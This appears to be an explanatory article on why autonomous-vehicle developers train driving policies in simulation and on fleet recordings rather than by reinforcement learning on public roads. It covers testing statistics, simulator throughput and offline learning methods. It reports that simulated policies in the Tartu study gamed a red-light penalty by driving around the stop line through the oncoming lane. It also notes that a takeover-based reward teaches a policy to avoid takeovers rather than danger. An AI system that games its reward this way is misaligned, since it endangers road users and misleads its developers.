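$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

Here λ<sub>0</sub> is the benchmark rate and λ<sub>1</sub> is the true new rate. The two numbers on top correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The fleet can detect a 20% fall from one intervention per kilometre in 124 km, little more than 1 km per car. Detecting a 20% fall from one per 10,000 km takes 1.24 million km, or 41 days, during which a policy that learned every night would have changed about 40 times.

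The rarity of interventions is a good reason not to rely on them, but a weaker reason to keep learning off the road. A car could also learn from rewards that arrive at every step, such as one for smooth braking, and interventions are just as rare in the recordings a company uses for training off the road. Simulation helps because engineers can rebuild a single intervention and let the policy practise it thousands of times, while most practice on the road would be routine. *TerraZero*, a paper from the simulation company Applied Intuition, describes most recorded miles as the kind of driving a policy gains least from.

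### Exploration in traffic

Developers openly say that exploration is dangerous. *World Engine*, co-written by Huawei researchers, presents simulation as a way to avoid the physical risks of exploring in the real world. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by Tartu researchers, says that RL needs far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads.

Even a very small risk per action adds up. Suppose the 100 cars average 30 km/h, choose ten actions a second and explore on 1% of them. The fleet then takes 360,000 exploratory actions a day. If one in a million causes a crash that the safety driver can't prevent, the fleet has such a crash about every three days. Human drivers covering the same distance would have a reported crash about every 28 days, at the 2013 US rate that Kalra and Paddock give.

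Unlike the safety driver, a cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to take part in the trial or trained for it. Mistakes on the road also cannot be undone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive said there is no "reboot or reload or refresh" for AI in the physical world. His target was rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems, not on-road RL, but the point applies at least as well to deliberate experiments.

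Dangerous situations are also hard to repeat. An algorithm such as GRPO compares several attempts at the same scene. If a child runs out from behind a van, the car gets one attempt, and repeating the scene would put the child in danger again. A test track with a dummy can recreate some of these events, but only those someone has thought of. Waymo (2026) says that finding every rare case on the road is impossible, and that it uses closed-loop simulation to discover some before its cars encounter them.

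Engineers could make exploration safer by letting the car vary its driving only slightly. For example, a car might vary its distance from parked cars between 1.5 and 1.7 metres. It could learn which distance gives a smoother ride, but would learn almost nothing about emergency swerves.

### A new policy needs new evidence

Road tests measure how safe one version of a policy is, and a later version may behave differently. Companies don't appear to have publicly given this as a reason for avoiding on-road learning, but outside researchers have calculated how much testing it takes to measure a policy's safety.

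Kalra and Paddock used the reasoning behind the rule of three. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. The last column below shows how long the 100-car fleet would take to drive that far.

| Human rate to match, per 100 million miles | Distance without a failure | Time for 100 cars at 300 km a day |
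|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles (443 million km) | 40 years |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (6.3 million km) | 7 months |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (2.6 million km) | 3 months |

A single failure makes the required distance longer. Showing that a car causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would fall short of the 275-million-mile target even if one unchanged version had driven all of them.

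Researchers disagree about how much tests of an earlier software version should count after an update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires evidence from the same version, and describes older data as probably unusable for machine-learned parts because engineers can't explain how those parts make decisions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, allow partial credit for earlier tests, depending on how sure the engineers are that the update did no harm.

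Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road test, that version A is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Because of this prior confidence, they need only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that A is at least as safe as a human. They then retrain A to make version B, and are 99% confident that B is no worse than A.

Zhao and colleagues work out the most pessimistic view that fits these beliefs. It gives a probability of 0.89 that both versions reach the goal and 0.10 that both are only borderline, with a death rate at the human level. The remaining 0.01 is for the possibility that A is almost perfect and B is borderline. If A has driven *n*<sub>A</sub> miles and B has driven *n*<sub>B</sub>, all without a death, the confidence in B is approximately:

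$$C \approx \frac{0.89}{0.89 + 0.10\,e^{-p(n_A+n_B)} + 0.01\,e^{-p\,n_B}}$$

Here *p* is the human death rate per mile. A's miles reduce the 0.10 term, because two borderline versions would be less likely to get that far without a death, but not the 0.01 term, because a fault that only B has wouldn't show up in A's record. After A's 69 million miles, B therefore needs about 19 million of its own.

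If the engineers were certain that B was no worse, it would need none. If they were only 80% confident, it would need about 170 million. That is more than A needed, because the engineers had strong reasons to trust A before testing it, while their trust in B depends on a doubtful comparison.

On-road learning makes this comparison harder to defend. If each nightly update independently has a 1% chance of making the car worse, the chance that 69 updates all do no harm is about one half. If nobody tests an update before the car uses it, it is hard to justify assuming that the risk is as low as 1%.

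A similar method can reuse evidence when driving conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) gave the example of a car tested in winter and then used in summer, with 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. In this case, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones. They left software updates for future work.

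A downward trend in disengagements isn't enough to show that a car is safe, because a policy can need less help every month and still get worse at handling a rare situation that could kill someone. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, a period with many software updates, and found that the models could help to plan tests. The 2020 paper argues against using such trends to claim that a car is safe.

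Every update requires new evidence, including those trained in simulation. But with a central release, the company has only one policy to test and can take as long as it needs.

### More attempts in a simulator

*TerraZero* compares how fast different simulators run. An agent step moves one simulated road user forward by one moment. The figures for Gigaflow and Waymax come from their own developers, and Applied Intuition measured the others.

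| Simulator | Hardware | Agent steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | Eight server graphics processors | 2.8 million |
| TerraZero | One server graphics processor | 1.3 million |
| PufferDrive | One server graphics processor | 745,000 |
| Gigaflow | Eight server graphics processors | 530,000 |
| Waymax | One server graphics processor | 319,000 |

If each step lasts a tenth of a second, TerraZero's 1.3 million steps per second on one processor equal 36 hours of experience every second. At that rate, it would take 28 seconds to match the 1,000 hours the 100-car fleet collects in a day.

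These simulators are fast because they calculate positions and speeds instead of drawing camera images. According to *TerraZero*, simulators that produce realistic images, such as CARLA, run at tens of frames per second. A policy that drives from camera images therefore has to train much more slowly, or learn from a simplified map, as in the MILER tests.

More simulated driving doesn't guarantee a better policy, either. The Tartu team trained two networks on the same kind of processor for eight to ten days each. One trained on 630 years of driving and the other, a slower design, on 57. On one set of CARLA routes, the network trained on 57 years completed 84% of the distance on average, compared with 56% for the other, although it ran more red lights.

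Waymo and Applied Intuition both state that simulation provides practice that roads can't. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and more than 20 million on real roads, a ratio of about 500 to 1. This explains why companies train in simulation, but it doesn't rule out some extra learning on the road. Road driving would add so little experience that its value would have to come from being real.

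### Learning from the fleet's recordings

Companies still use real experience, by retraining the policy on the fleet's recordings and testing it before the next release.

One way to train on these recordings is *offline RL*, in which the software learns from a fixed set of data. Each recorded moment can supply a transition like those in Wayve's replay buffer, but the policy can't try new actions.

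Suppose the fleet always waits behind stopped buses. The recordings contain no attempt to overtake one, so the critic has to estimate the value of overtaking without any examples. If the estimate is too high, Q-learning selects overtaking as the best action and passes the mistaken value back to earlier moments. A car learning on the road would eventually overtake, get a poor result and correct the estimate. In offline RL nothing corrects it, so many methods penalise actions that are rare in the data, which keeps the policy close to what the fleet already does.

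Engineers can avoid this problem by recreating the street in simulation and letting the policy try to overtake there. Waymo also combines recordings from its cars with reinforcement learning in simulation.

Researchers have also developed ways to learn from takeovers without strictly using RL. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University, deals with drivers who intervene too late. If a driver brakes a second late, the software can move the recorded braking a second earlier and use the result as a candidate plan. It also creates candidates by varying the deployed policy's plans. A second network, trained on expert driving and takeover records, ranks the candidates. The software changes a training example only if a candidate scores better than the original, and it leaves examples of ordinary driving unchanged. In simulated scenes rebuilt from real ones, the retrained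 policy succeeded more often overall than both the deployed policy and one that copied the takeovers directly.

*TakeAD* (2025) collects an expert's takeovers through a process modelled on those in real cars. It first uses DAgger to imitate the expert, then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of a better action *a*<sup>+</sup> and a worse one *a*<sup>−</sup>. The standard DPO loss is:

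$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right]\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the policy before this stage. Suppose the expert brakes when the policy would have kept its speed. With β at 1, if training raises the probability of braking from 0.09 to 0.18 and lowers that of keeping speed from 0.90 to 0.81, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. DPO has the same mathematical basis as RL with a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy, but it doesn't need a hand-written reward or exploration.

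Both works show that takeover data can improve a policy after the drive, but neither is evidence that a company has used offline RL to update its cars.

### The case for learning on the road

"Learning to Drive in a Day" (Kendall et al., 2018) is still the clearest published argument for RL from a company. It says that RL gives a car a way to correct its own driving, and it relies on the safety driver's judgement rather than a detailed reward.

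The Tartu policies show why human judgement can be better than a written rule. The researchers penalised a simulated car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. A safety driver would have taken over the first time a real car did this.

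But people can judge a policy without being in a moving car. Engineers can watch simulated drives, as the Tartu team did, and correct the reward. People can also compare recorded drives, and the software can learn from their preferences. A reward based on a safety driver's takeovers is also flawed, since the policy learns to avoid takeovers rather than danger.

Simulators can also be wrong about things a road test would reveal at once. The Tartu policies had trouble even when they moved from one simulator to another, and made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team varied how strongly each training car responded to steering and acceleration. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the self-driving company Waabi claimed a "realism score" of 99.7% for its simulator. Waabi calculated the score with its own method, and a high average could still hide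 large errors in rare situations. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, said companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic.

Fleet recordings answer much of this objection, because engineers can study the surprises they capture. But the recordings can't show how people would react to something the policy has never done. If a new policy merges more assertively, other drivers may close gaps that they left open for the old one. A supervised test of the new version would also reveal this, so companies that avoid on-road learning mostly just find out later.

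Kendall and colleagues also suggested ways to learn off the road, such as training on ordinary dashcam footage and building simulations realistic enough for a policy to transfer directly to a real car.

Zhao and colleagues describe a possible argument that a car might learn more safely if its engineers kept a separate safety system fixed. If that system is simple, well tested and catches most dangerous mistakes, the car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because learning also changes which mistakes the safety system has to catch. For example, the system might stop 99.9% of late braking but only 90% of slow drifts out of the lane. If 1,000 mistakes a month shift from late braking to drifting, the number of those that get through rises from 1 to 100.

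On-road learning looks most reasonable for small tasks with limits fixed in advance, such as comfort. For example, the cruise control in the Nashville Nissans had three gap settings. A car could try each setting on different trips, record how often the driver changed it, and learn which one that driver preferred. The car would get feedback on most trips and try only settings the carmaker already considered safe, and engineers could test all three before selling the car. The benefit would be small, though, because the driver can just press the button. No company appears to have published a road trial of RL for this purpose.

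### Has imitation reduced the need?

One plausible reason is that imitation learning has improved, though no company seems to have said so. In 2018, RL taught a car to follow one lane. Imitation learning can now teach a policy to do that and much more, using recordings that are far easier to collect than on-road RL experience. *World Engine* describes modern systems trained on fleet recordings as driving about as well as people in the vast majority of everyday situations.

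Imitation learning has not removed the need for other training. After its 2019 tests, Wayve noted that performance often improves with the logarithm of the amount of data. If going from 15 to 30 hours of data brings a certain improvement, the next equal improvement takes another 30 hours and the one after that another 60. The handling of rare dangers improves even more slowly, because most of the added hours don't contain any.

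RL is therefore used mostly for the rare, dangerous driving that is hardest to practise on a public road. Policies can also be trained off the road without imitation. The TerraZero policies learned entirely by trial and error in simulation, without human examples, and one of them led two public benchmarks for driving policies, both of which are also simulated.
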